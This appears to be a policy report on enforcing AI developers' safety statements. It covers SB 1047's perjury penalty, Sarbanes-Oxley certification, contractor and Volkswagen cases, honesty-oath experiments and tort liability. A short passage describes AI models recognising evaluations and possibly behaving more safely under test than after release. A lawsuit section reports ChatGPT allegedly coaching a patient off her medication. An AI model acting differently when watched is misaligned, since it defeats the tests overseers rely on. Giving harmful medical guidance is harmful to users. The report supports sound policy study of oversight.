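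A penalty of perjury also signals that the state takes the document seriously. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that the penalty is used more often to stress the need for truth than to imprison people. The signal is probably weaker than it sounds, because Californians also sign driver's license forms under penalty of perjury.

### Proof, discretion and cautious officers

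According to a Brookings commentary, which gives no figures, prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is hard to prove. Perjury in an AI safety certificate would probably be harder to prosecute than perjury in most documents, because much of the certificate is judgement and the company holds most of the evidence.

Prosecutors would have had a good deal of discretion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office that would have received the certificates, would have reviewed them and advised the Attorney General on violations. But perjury is an ordinary crime, so prosecutors would have decided whether to bring charges. Brookings reports warnings that an ambitious prosecutor could have used the threat against companies. The six elements make an honest officer unlikely to be convicted,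 but an investigation can begin on much less than proof, and it is expensive and frightening even if it ends without a charge. After a disaster, the certificate would have been one of the first documents investigators read.

Some officers might refuse to sign. The bill allowed the chief technology officer or anyone more senior to sign, so a reluctant technology chief would pass the decision up to the chief executive. If nobody would sign, the company would be in breach and the state would have good reason to ask why, which is arguably the purpose of the penalty.

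A greater worry is that officers might sign something narrower. Their lawyers would tell them to replace claims about what happened with claims about what the team had reported, and to mention every risk that anyone had ever raised. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter from the venture capital firm, predicted that startups' lawyers would insist on a "litany of risks" that made the certificates less informative. It cited Joost Impink and colleagues' study of financial disclosure, in which analysts made worse decisions once the volume of disclosures passed a certain level. That finding concerns how readers handle too much disclosure, and does not establish that a threat of perjury makes signers pad their documents. Still, the prediction is plausible, because adding a remote risk takes the signer almost no effort and deprives a prosecutor of an argument. The Frontier Model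 Division, which was to prescribe the certificate's format, could have limited the problem.

### The 2024 dispute

Successive drafts of SB 1047 applied the penalty of perjury to more documents. The California Legislature's draft of 8 April applied it only to the certificate a developer filed before training to claim that a model would not be dangerous. A later April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extended it to the annual certificate. By 5 June it also covered the certificate due after a developer tested a finished model.

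Y Combinator, an early-stage startup investor, organized a letter against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the letter's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made much the same claim and pointed to the maximum sentence of four years. It said developers would have to imagine every harmful use of every app built on their models, and could face perjury charges if they missed one.

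The trade group also quoted an article by Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In his example, a hacker who speaks broken English has a chatbot write a phishing email. The hacker uses the email to steal passwords, and breaks into a wastewater plant with his own code. Ball wrote that the chatbot's developer "might be investigated for perjury", and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang.

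On 1 July 2024, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, as it does on a tax return, and that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". He said the same of harms that result from a model and wrong predictions about its performance. Brookings later quoted this reply with approval.

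The critics' claims are best checked against the California Legislature's draft of 5 June, because the Chamber of Progress quotes it and it was current shortly before Wiener replied. That draft did require developers to think about misuse, because anyone claiming the exemption before training had to allow for capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. A failure to anticipate misuse could therefore have made the certificate wrong, but the officer who signed it would not have committed perjury if she believed it was true. The Chamber of Progress was also wrong that everyone developing a large model had to affirm that it was safe, because claiming the exemption was optional.

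Section 125 would have given the critics a better argument, though it would probably still have failed. Neither Wiener's letter nor the Brookings commentary mentions the section. Nobody can know what an untrained model will be able to do, as the startup founder Chris Lengerich complained in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. So a prosecutor could have argued that an officer who certified an untrained model's limits without qualification was stating something she did not know to be true, and had committed perjury by signing. But the certificate had to explain the basis for the developer's conclusion, and the bill asked for less than certainty, so an officer who filled it in properly would not have claimed to know the model's limits. Still, Wiener oversimplified slightly when he said that only an intentional lie could be perjury.

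Ball's example of the hacker would have given prosecutors very little evidence of perjury. The hacker wrote all the malicious code himself and needed help only with his English, so his case might well fall outside the June draft's definition of a hazardous capability. Even if it didn't, the officer would have signed without knowing that the hacker existed. The comparison with Ford also misunderstands what perjury punishes. A Ford executive would commit perjury only by doing something like certifying crash tests that the company never ran. However, Ball wrote only of an investigation, and the elements of perjury do much less to prevent an investigation than a conviction.

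The Assembly had already removed the exemption and the certificate required before training when Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener on 2 August. The firm still objected that developers would have to certify their products' risks "even before those products are made commercially available". The 3 July draft gave developers up to 30 days after release to submit the first certificate.

The firm had a stronger point when it quoted the draft's requirement to describe the "nature and magnitude" of possible harms, which is a matter of judgement. It agreed that perjury requires purposeful conduct but said that the legal test was willfulness, meaning a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts. That is roughly what "willfully" means, but the prosecution must also prove that the signer knew the statement was false and intended to certify falsely. The firm feared that an officer could face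 charges for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The draft covered only harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable", so an officer would have had a good defense if she omitted a risk she honestly thought remote. She would not have had one if she hid a risk that her company's own tests had flagged, and it is hard to see why she should have one in that case.

The two sides also disagreed about whose officers were at risk. Wiener said startups were exempt because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several startups it had funded had raised well over that amount. The threshold was based on a model's training cost, not the company's age, so the founder of a very well-funded startup might have had to sign.

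### What the August amendments left

Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the penalty. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill, that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability". The certificates became statements of compliance, which went to the Attorney General because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The official summary of earlier drafts had noted that the bill would expand the crime of perjury, but the summary in the California Legislature's final version no longer mentions this.

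What sanction remained for an officer who lied is less clear. Calvin wrote that the new statements conformed with existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, and Brookings called this law California's standard civil liability for lying in such documents, but neither named a statute. Section 129 of the California Penal Code punishes false reports that the law requires people to make under oath, but the final bill did not require an oath.

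The amendments moved the start of the yearly audits from 2028 to 2026 and allowed the Attorney General to seek civil penalties from auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations in their reports. The bill set no equivalent penalty for the company's own officers.

Brookings thought that dropping the penalty of perjury "might not make much difference" because convictions are so rare. That rarity suggests few officers would have gone to prison, but even a remote chance of prison might still have persuaded some of them to read the test logs.

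Another August amendment made the loss more serious by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The June and July drafts had no such condition, although Wiener's July letter had said that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe followed. Under the July draft, an officer who certified tests that were never run, for a model that never hurt anyone, would have risked prison, and her company would have risked a penalty in the millions. After August, the bill itself gave the state little more than a court order to use against the same lie.

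## What penalties for false certification have done in other fields

No AI safety law with a penalty of perjury has yet taken effect, so nobody has seen how that threat affects companies' safety statements. The closest evidence comes from US corporate finance, where chief executives have personally certified their companies' accounts since 2002. Federal contractors and carmakers also risk heavy penalties for false certification, and psychologists have tested whether signing an honesty declaration makes people lie less.

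### Sworn accounts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what public companies disclose. On 27 June 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies, it ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to make sworn statements about their recent financial reports. An officer could swear that the reports were accurate or explain under oath why they were not, so one who had found a problem could comply without lying.

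Nearly all the officers swore that their reports were accurate. The SEC (2002) announced that 691 of the companies had reports due on 14 August, and that officers at 16 of those had not certified theirs. Every company that failed to certify was already bankrupt or in well-publicized accounting trouble (Hirtle 2003, *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*), so the oath revealed very little that investors did not already know.

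Congress extended certification to all public companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. The act has two separate certificates, and Section 302 creates the civil one. In each annual and quarterly report, the two officers state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. The SEC can sue over a false certificate even if the officer was only negligent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), a summary of a law review article by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, goes further, reading the section as implying strict liability, under which an officer's care would be no defense.

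Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes false certification of financial reports a crime. The US Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2015) requires officers to certify that a report complies fully with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances "in all material respects". An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so "willfully", though the section does not define how that differs from doing so knowingly. By comparison, California's maximum prison sentence for perjury is four years.

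### How investors reacted

If the oath gave investors useful news, share prices should have moved when officers took it. Researchers tested this with event studies, which estimate how a share usually moves with the market and treat any difference from that estimate on the day of the oath as an abnormal return.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied 688 companies that faced the August deadline to certify. They found no significant abnormal returns for companies that certified or for those that did not, and called certification a "non-event". Trading volume and price volatility did not change significantly either. They thought the most likely reason was that investors could already tell which companies had transparent accounts.

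Griffin (2003), who studied the same order with David Lont, criticized this design. Most companies that missed the deadline certified later, so the two groups differed mainly in timing. Bhattacharya and colleagues had also compared volatility around certification with an average that included some days that certification might have affected, which made any effect harder to detect. Griffin and Lont instead compared each company's price swings with its swings around filings in earlier years. They found larger swings when the SEC's order took effect, when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley and when companies first certified. That suggests investors were paying attention, but it doesn't mean they trusted the accounts more. Griffin attributed the swings to uncertainty, and possibly confusion, about what certification would cost.

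A third study, *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), reports that companies whose officers certified had positive abnormal returns on average, and presents this as evidence that the oath made disclosures more credible. All three studies examined the same order, so their results probably differ more because of method than because of the companies.

Hirtle looked only at banks, because outsiders find it hard to value their loans and trading positions. The order covered 44 bank holding companies, and she dropped four that did little ordinary banking. All of them certified. On the day a bank certified, its shares rose by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 percent more than expected, which was not statistically significant. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2 percent, and banks that had not yet certified also rose more than expected that day. Hirtle attributes this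 wider rise to the first two certificates reassuring investors about the other banks. When she added the returns from 31 July to those from each bank's own certification day, the average gain was between 0.85 and 1 percent.

That total depends heavily on a single day, which Hirtle added because of a pattern in the data. It was also the day after Sarbanes-Oxley became law. She checked for a wider cause by looking at the next 25 largest banks, which the order did not cover, and found no significant reaction. News about the act should have moved their shares too, so this result makes her explanation more plausible. In the following year, analysts' earnings forecasts for the certifying banks also varied less, though she calls that evidence preliminary.

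The banks are the most relevant of these companies for AI, because outsiders can't easily see inside an AI developer either. Hirtle found larger gains at banks with more risky lending and more assets that they could quickly shift, which suggests that an oath is worth most at companies that are hardest for outsiders to assess. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, argue that a chief executive's background also affects how credible investors find the certificate. But a 1 percent gain in share price can't show that the oath made anyone more honest. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and all 40 banks may have had accurate accounts before their officers had to swear to them.

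*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that, among companies that could choose whether to certify their accounts, those that did were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their income. The study suggests that mandatory certification under section 302 may therefore improve the credibility of companies that would not have certified voluntarily. However, companies with clean accounts have the least to fear from certifying, so those that certified may have done so because they were already honest. Dishonest companies that are required to certify might sign false certificates without changing their accounts.

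Sarbanes-Oxley also changed the rules for auditors and boards, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the signature. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of studies of the act, concludes that existing research designs could not support even provisional causal claims about its full range of effects. Researchers who started out thinking the act was very good or very bad had little reason to change their minds.

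### Prosecutions under Sarbanes-Oxley

Richard Scrushy, who founded the rehabilitation and medical services chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the act. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports that the company overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion and that many people considered the case among the strongest of its kind. The first indictment, in November 2003, had 85 counts. The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) records that a new indictment in September 2004 cut the number to 58 but added charges of perjury and obstruction of justice. By the end of the trial, 36 counts remained, only one of them for false certification.

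Five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth testified that Scrushy was involved in the fraud. He did not take the stand. On 28 June 2005, a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on every count. The Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) reported that some legal experts blamed the venue, because Scrushy was a well-known local philanthropist. Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* also thought the prosecution had brought too many charges, which left the jurors with a 37-page verdict form.

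The failure of the certification charge is easier to explain, because it required proof of the same knowledge as the fraud charges. Jurors who were not convinced that Scrushy knew about the fraud could hardly find that he knowingly certified false accounts. The charge therefore gave prosecutors an extra penalty to seek without making their case easier to prove.

Scrushy did much worse in civil proceedings. He settled the SEC's accounting fraud claims for $81 million in 2007, and two years later a court found him liable for $2.88 billion, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). Part of the reason is probably that civil plaintiffs need only show that their claims are more likely true than not. His lawyers said he could not pay the judgment.

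Prosecutors have won some certification cases. In one, an Indiana jury convicted Jeffrey Wilson, chief executive of Imperial Petroleum. The Department of Justice's *Securities Fraud Related to Biodiesel Fraud Scheme Convicted in Jury Trial* lists false certification alongside securities fraud, false reports to the SEC, and lies to the company's auditor and federal investigators. The judge sentenced Wilson to 10 years in prison and ordered him to pay about $16.5 million in restitution, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, according to Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2018). Wilson's false certificates covered up a biodiesel fraud, and prosecutors had plenty of other evidence of that fraud.

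After the 2008 financial crisis, prosecutors had many more certificates to examine. In CNNMoney's *Why no jail time for Wall Street* (2010), the investor Jim Chanos complained that the government had not brought one major Sarbanes-Oxley case over the crisis. The article suggests that Scrushy's acquittal had made prosecutors wary.

The SEC's civil record is similar, even though the SEC does not have to prove that an officer lied. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs over their certificates from 2020 to 2024. In fiscal year 2023 alone, it filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds. In more than 20 years, it has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and it has apparently brought only one solely over an intentionally false one. It normally adds the certification claim to a fraud case, usually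 against officers of small companies. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) describes enforcement against officers of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as "nearly nonexistent".

Steinberg and Steinberg treat this as neglect by the SEC and think that better enforcement would make companies' reports more accurate. Their data show how rarely the SEC uses the rule but not how often officers break it, and there would also be few cases if the threat of prison persuaded most officers to check their accounts properly. However, the SEC's heavy focus on small companies supports the charge of neglect, since it seems unlikely that officers of large companies almost never sign carelessly.

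Officers who would escape a perjury charge can still be held liable under the civil rules. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint against a chief executive who had allegedly signed both a financial filing and its certificate without reading either. The complaint also alleged many worse things, including forged auditors' reports, but Posner notes that the SEC could apply the same charge to far milder conduct. An appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016, summarized by Justia) that officers may have to give up pay after their company corrects its accounts, even if someone else's misconduct made the correction necessary. That possibility gives officers a good reason to look for fraud by their subordinates.

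### Cybersecurity claims by federal contractors

The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, relies on damages and rewards for whistleblowers instead of prison. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or makes a false statement material to one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor gains little by not checking whether its claims are true.

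The act also lets an insider sue on the government's behalf. She files her complaint under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. She generally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if it does, and 25 to 30 percent if she pursues the case alone. If a false statement cost the government $2 million, the contractor could owe $6 million in damages, and the insider could receive as much as $1.8 million.

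In October 2021, the Justice Department announced that it would use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Many defense contractors must meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, and report a score, from −203 to a perfect 110, based on how many they have met.

The defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. The company did not update its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and the insider who had sued received $851,000 of that.

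Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by Brian Markus, its former head of cybersecurity. He alleged that it had misled the government about its compliance when it won contracts. The Justice Department had declined to take over his case, but he pursued it to the second day of trial and received $2.61 million. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 over allegations about 15 contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, including that it had misstated when it would fix known gaps. The former chief information officer of its research laboratory brought the suit and received $250,000. Neither settlement included a finding of liability.

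In each case, the person who sued had inside knowledge of the systems, and the government did not have to wait for a hacker to exploit them. The settlements are poor evidence of deterrence, though, because nobody knows how many other contractors corrected their scores because of them or how many still report false ones.

### Volkswagen's diesel certificates

Regulation with detailed technical standards can still depend on companies to report truthfully. US limits on car exhaust are very precise, and the nitrogen oxide limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.07 grams per mile. To sell a model, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which bases its decision largely on the maker's own tests and its description of the emission controls. The agency retests only some models.

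Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel models from 2009 to 2015 without disclosing that their software detected laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the deception, because the cars passed it.

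An outside research group discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation expected diesel cars sold in the United States to be cleaner than those sold in Europe, and commissioned West Virginia University to measure them. The university's engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

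After the results came out in 2014, California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator's tests showed that the update had not solved the problem. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the agencies made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. A federal judge sentenced one of its engineers, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years.

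Federal law already punished false statements to the EPA when Volkswagen applied for its first certificate, but this evidently did not deter the company. The precise emissions limit didn't deter Volkswagen either, but it made the results very hard to explain away once somebody measured the cars under conditions the company did not control.

### Experiments on signing

Some supporters of attestations hope that signing one makes people more honest by reminding them of their duty, regardless of the penalty. For several years, the best-known evidence for this was *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012) by Shu, Mazar and colleagues. In one experiment, 101 people solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. Of those who signed an honesty declaration at the top of the form, 37 percent overstated their scores, compared with 79 percent of those who signed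 at the bottom. The paper also reported a field test with about 13,500 car insurance customers, in which those who signed at the top said they had driven about 10 percent more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

The same researchers and two new colleagues later tried to repeat the result in five related experiments and found no effect. They then repeated the original tax experiment with 1,235 people and again found none, as they reported in *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020).

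In 2021, three behavioral scientists who write the blog Data Colada examined the insurance data. The customers' mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, unlike real driving patterns. The bloggers concluded that somebody had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper that September. Two years later, they reported signs that someone had also tampered with the data from the tax experiment.

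These studies mostly concerned where people sign. *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an oath helps at all. Its 21,506 British and American participants played an online game in which they could earn more by underreporting their income for tax. Compared with no oath, ten of the 21 oaths tested raised honest reporting significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect.

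A well-worded oath can therefore reduce lying a little when people are alone, the sums are small and nobody will punish them. It is hard to say whether it would still do so for a technology officer signing a safety certificate, who would have lawyers, colleagues and perhaps millions of dollars in stock to think about.

### From accounts to AI risk

A company's accounts mostly describe past events, under rules that its auditors also use. If it reports $3 billion in revenue, an outsider with access to its books can apply the same rules and check. Accounts also contain some forecasts, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, and these are among the hardest items to challenge. A statement about AI risk often concerns what strangers might do with a model next year, and that risk has no agreed unit of measurement. MORSECORP's consultant could recalculate the company's score because the scoring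 method was public, but nobody could calculate in the same way how far a developer had understated the risk of a biological attack.

The evidence applies much better to the factual parts of an AI attestation. A claim that a company ran six named tests before release is similar to a claim that it installed a particular security control.

Certification charges under Sarbanes-Oxley usually accompany a fraud case, which provides most of the evidence and punishment. An AI developer that lied about its safety tests might not have defrauded anyone, unless investors or customers relied on the lie. Without a fraud case, prosecutors would have to rely on the false certificate alone, and the SEC has apparently done that only once for a deliberate lie.

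Treble damages would be hard to copy too. The False Claims Act multiplies a loss to the government, and a false safety statement may cause no loss until a catastrophe occurs. Rewards for insiders would be easier to adopt, but they depend on the size of the penalty. Under SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, a 30 percent share would be $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid AI engineer to risk her career.

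An AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance. If such a model behaved more safely during tests than after release, an officer could honestly certify results that understated the risk, and penalties for perjury could not prevent this.

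## How lawsuits enforce a developer's safety duties

A company can describe its tests truthfully and still release a dangerous model. It cannot then be penalized for false statements, but it can be sued for breaching its duty to be careful. An attorney general can bring such a suit if a statute creates the duty. An injured person can bring one under tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm.

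### A suit by the Attorney General

SB 1047 never took effect, but it is the most useful bill to examine because it would have imposed a general duty of reasonable care, which SB 53 does not. Suppose a developer uses $200 million of computing power to train a model and releases it after two days of testing. A criminal group then follows the model's precise instructions to attack a city's water system, causing $600 million in damage.

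Under the California Legislature's final text, only the Attorney General could have sued the developer for breaking the act, although employees could have sued over retaliation. The act would have required developers to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, to put safeguards in place against critical harms, so the state would not have had to argue that the developer owed anyone a duty. This attack would have been large enough to count as a critical harm.

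The main dispute would have been over whether the developer had breached that duty. The court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

To collect a penalty for the attack, the state would also have had to show that the breach caused the damage. The developer might have replied that ten days of testing would have missed the problem too. The act also excluded harms caused by information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the developer could have argued that the model only repeated such information.

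If the state won, the bill would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The court could also have ordered the developer to change its conduct, cover the state's legal costs and pay damages, including punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The bill would have voided any contract that shifted the liability to customers.

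The first version of the California bill based the penalty percentages on the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. Later versions used average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, approved of this change because a developer could no longer shrink its penalty through creative accounting. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, objected to using training costs at all, since they may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. In the example, $20 million is about 3 percent of the harm, and the maximum would still be $20 million if the attack had caused $6 billion in harm. Most of the financial deterrent would therefore have had to come from damages.

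The August 2024 amendments also changed the standard of care. Until then, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required "reasonable care" instead, which shifted the focus from how much confidence the plan justified to how sensibly the developer had behaved. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that reasonable care is the most common test in tort law. The change probably made it somewhat easier for developers to defend themselves, but it also let judges draw on many earlier cases. Developers already owed this duty under tort law, so the bill mainly added state enforcement.

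### Whether the state had to wait for harm

Another of the August amendments limited only the civil penalties the state could seek before harm occurred, as Calvin wrote. The final text lists the remedies one by one, and the condition about harm appears only in the item on the 10 and 30 percent penalties, so it does not apply to court orders or damages. Some accounts wrongly describe the amendment as stopping the state from suing at all before harm occurred.

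Even those penalties could apply without any harm if there was an imminent risk to public safety. When harm did occur, it did not have to be catastrophic, because the penalty clause set no minimum amount of damage.

The amendment reversed the earlier arrangement, in which the condition applied to court orders and damages but not to civil penalties, according to the Assembly privacy committee's June analysis. After August, the state could ask for an order without meeting the condition. It might still have struggled to get one, because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

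Suppose the Attorney General learned that a developer was about to release a model without assessing it. She could have asked a judge to stop the release, but she would have needed evidence that the model might be dangerous, which the missing assessment was supposed to provide. A developer that had already released the model would have paid no civil penalty if the model turned out to be harmless. SB 53, by contrast, lets the state seek capped penalties without waiting for harm.

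### A suit by an injured person

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it. Within months, somebody uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Suppose the worm destroys a small clinic's computers, and the clinic sues the company for negligence.

The clinic has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is probably the easiest, because the general duty of reasonable care already applies. To prove breach, the clinic has to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have tested the model for misuse or added better safeguards. It will need expert witnesses, and many leading researchers have close professional or social ties to the developers.

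Causation is harder to prove. The clinic must first find out that the criminal used an AI model, and which one. It must then show that he could not have made the worm without the model, or that reasonable safeguards would have stopped him. If he could have got the same help from a rival's model, the company will argue that its carelessness made no difference.

The company can also argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the damage. Courts now tend to accept this defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned for years that criminals might misuse their models, so they will struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even when the misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Van der Merwe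 and colleagues expect states to differ over AI in the same way.

The clinic can easily prove its damage, because it has lost property. Tort law is much less useful for harms such as election interference, which rarely injure an identifiable person or destroy anything.

A clinic that lost $40,000 of equipment might not sue even if it had a good case, because its experts would cost more than it could win. Thousands of victims could share the cost, but they might live in states with different laws, which would make it harder to sue together. Most viable claims also settle before judgment, and other developers learn nothing from a settlement about what reasonable care requires. Cases that reach a final judgment can take years or even decades, and by then the model will be long obsolete. However, the prospect of years of expensive litigation can make a company more careful.

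### Plans, statutes and industry custom as evidence

A published safety plan can help the clinic in two ways. If the plan lists malware as a risk that the company tests for, the company can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a worm. If the company skipped a test it promised in the plan, a jury may well see this as carelessness. The company can reply that it had promised more than reasonable care requires. That is a fair argument, since otherwise the companies with the most ambitious plans would face the most liability.

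A family's lawyers have already used a company's published rules as evidence against it. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for stopping her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents' complaint relies on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. According to the complaint, the rulebook makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives less force to its guidance on medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed. If they are right about the rulebook, it is good evidence that a firm rule was possible, but it does not settle whether a reasonable company would have imposed one, because some medical information is useful. OpenAI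 had not yet answered the complaint in court.

Companies also have a reason not to write documents that a plaintiff could later use as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer may avoid investigating a risk for this reason. They suggest that legislators could require the investigation or treat it as evidence of care. SB 53 partly requires it by making large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments.

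The clinic could also argue that the developer broke a statute meant to prevent this kind of harm. Courts sometimes treat such a breach as conclusive evidence of negligence. A developer that broke SB 53 by skipping a promised malware test would have a weak defense if malware then caused damage. Publishing its framework a month late would not weaken its defense, since earlier publication would not have stopped the worm. The parties could also dispute whether a law aimed at catastrophes was meant to protect a clinic's computers.

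Industry custom has a similar but weaker effect. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already carry legal force. They mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework. In 2024, however, there was little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, so it was unclear how much weight a court would give the framework.

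A company can lose a lawsuit even if it followed industry custom. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found a tugboat owner at fault for the loss of barges and their cargo in a storm, because the tugboats towing them had no working radio receivers to pick up weather warnings. Most tugboats did not carry a receiver, but the court reasoned that one cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

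The same reasoning could apply if every AI developer tested for only two days. Suppose another week of testing would cost $2 million and reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. The extra week would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so a jury could find a company careless for skipping it. Similarly, courts usually treat compliance with regulation as evidence of care but not as a complete defense.

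### The case for strict liability

The injured person must therefore identify a precaution that the company should have taken. Weil thinks this is the wrong test for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliably safe. If no one had thought of a better safety method when the company released its model, proving that the company's plan was inadequate will be extremely hard. A company that risks liability only for breaking a safety plan may therefore concentrate on satisfying the Attorney General. Making it pay for any harm would give it a reason to develop new safety methods.

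He would therefore make developers strictly liable for harm that arises from the inherent dangers of these systems. He relies on the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which applies if an activity is not in common use and creates a highly significant, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model is certainly uncommon, but it is much more contestable whether the risk is significant enough, and the answer may differ between models. Courts also usually decline to apply strict liability to dangerous objects that a manufacturer has already sold. The rule would therefore fit a computer worm that escapes from a developer's laboratory better than one that a customer writes with the developer's model.

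According to Weil, the strongest objection to strict liability is that it would inhibit innovation. He replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so models that do more good than harm should still be profitable. This profitability depends on developers receiving enough of the benefit. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion of benefits and cause $3 billion of harm on average, while its developer would earn $2 billion. Society would gain a net $7 billion from its release, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion and would not release it. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this concern and do not settle on the best mix of negligence and strict liability.

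Strict liability also does not solve the problem of third-party misuse, because a victim still has to prove causation. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should have responsibility for misuse similar to that of nuclear power operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operator's security was inadequate. But the victim would then have to show that security was inadequate, which again means arguing about precautions.

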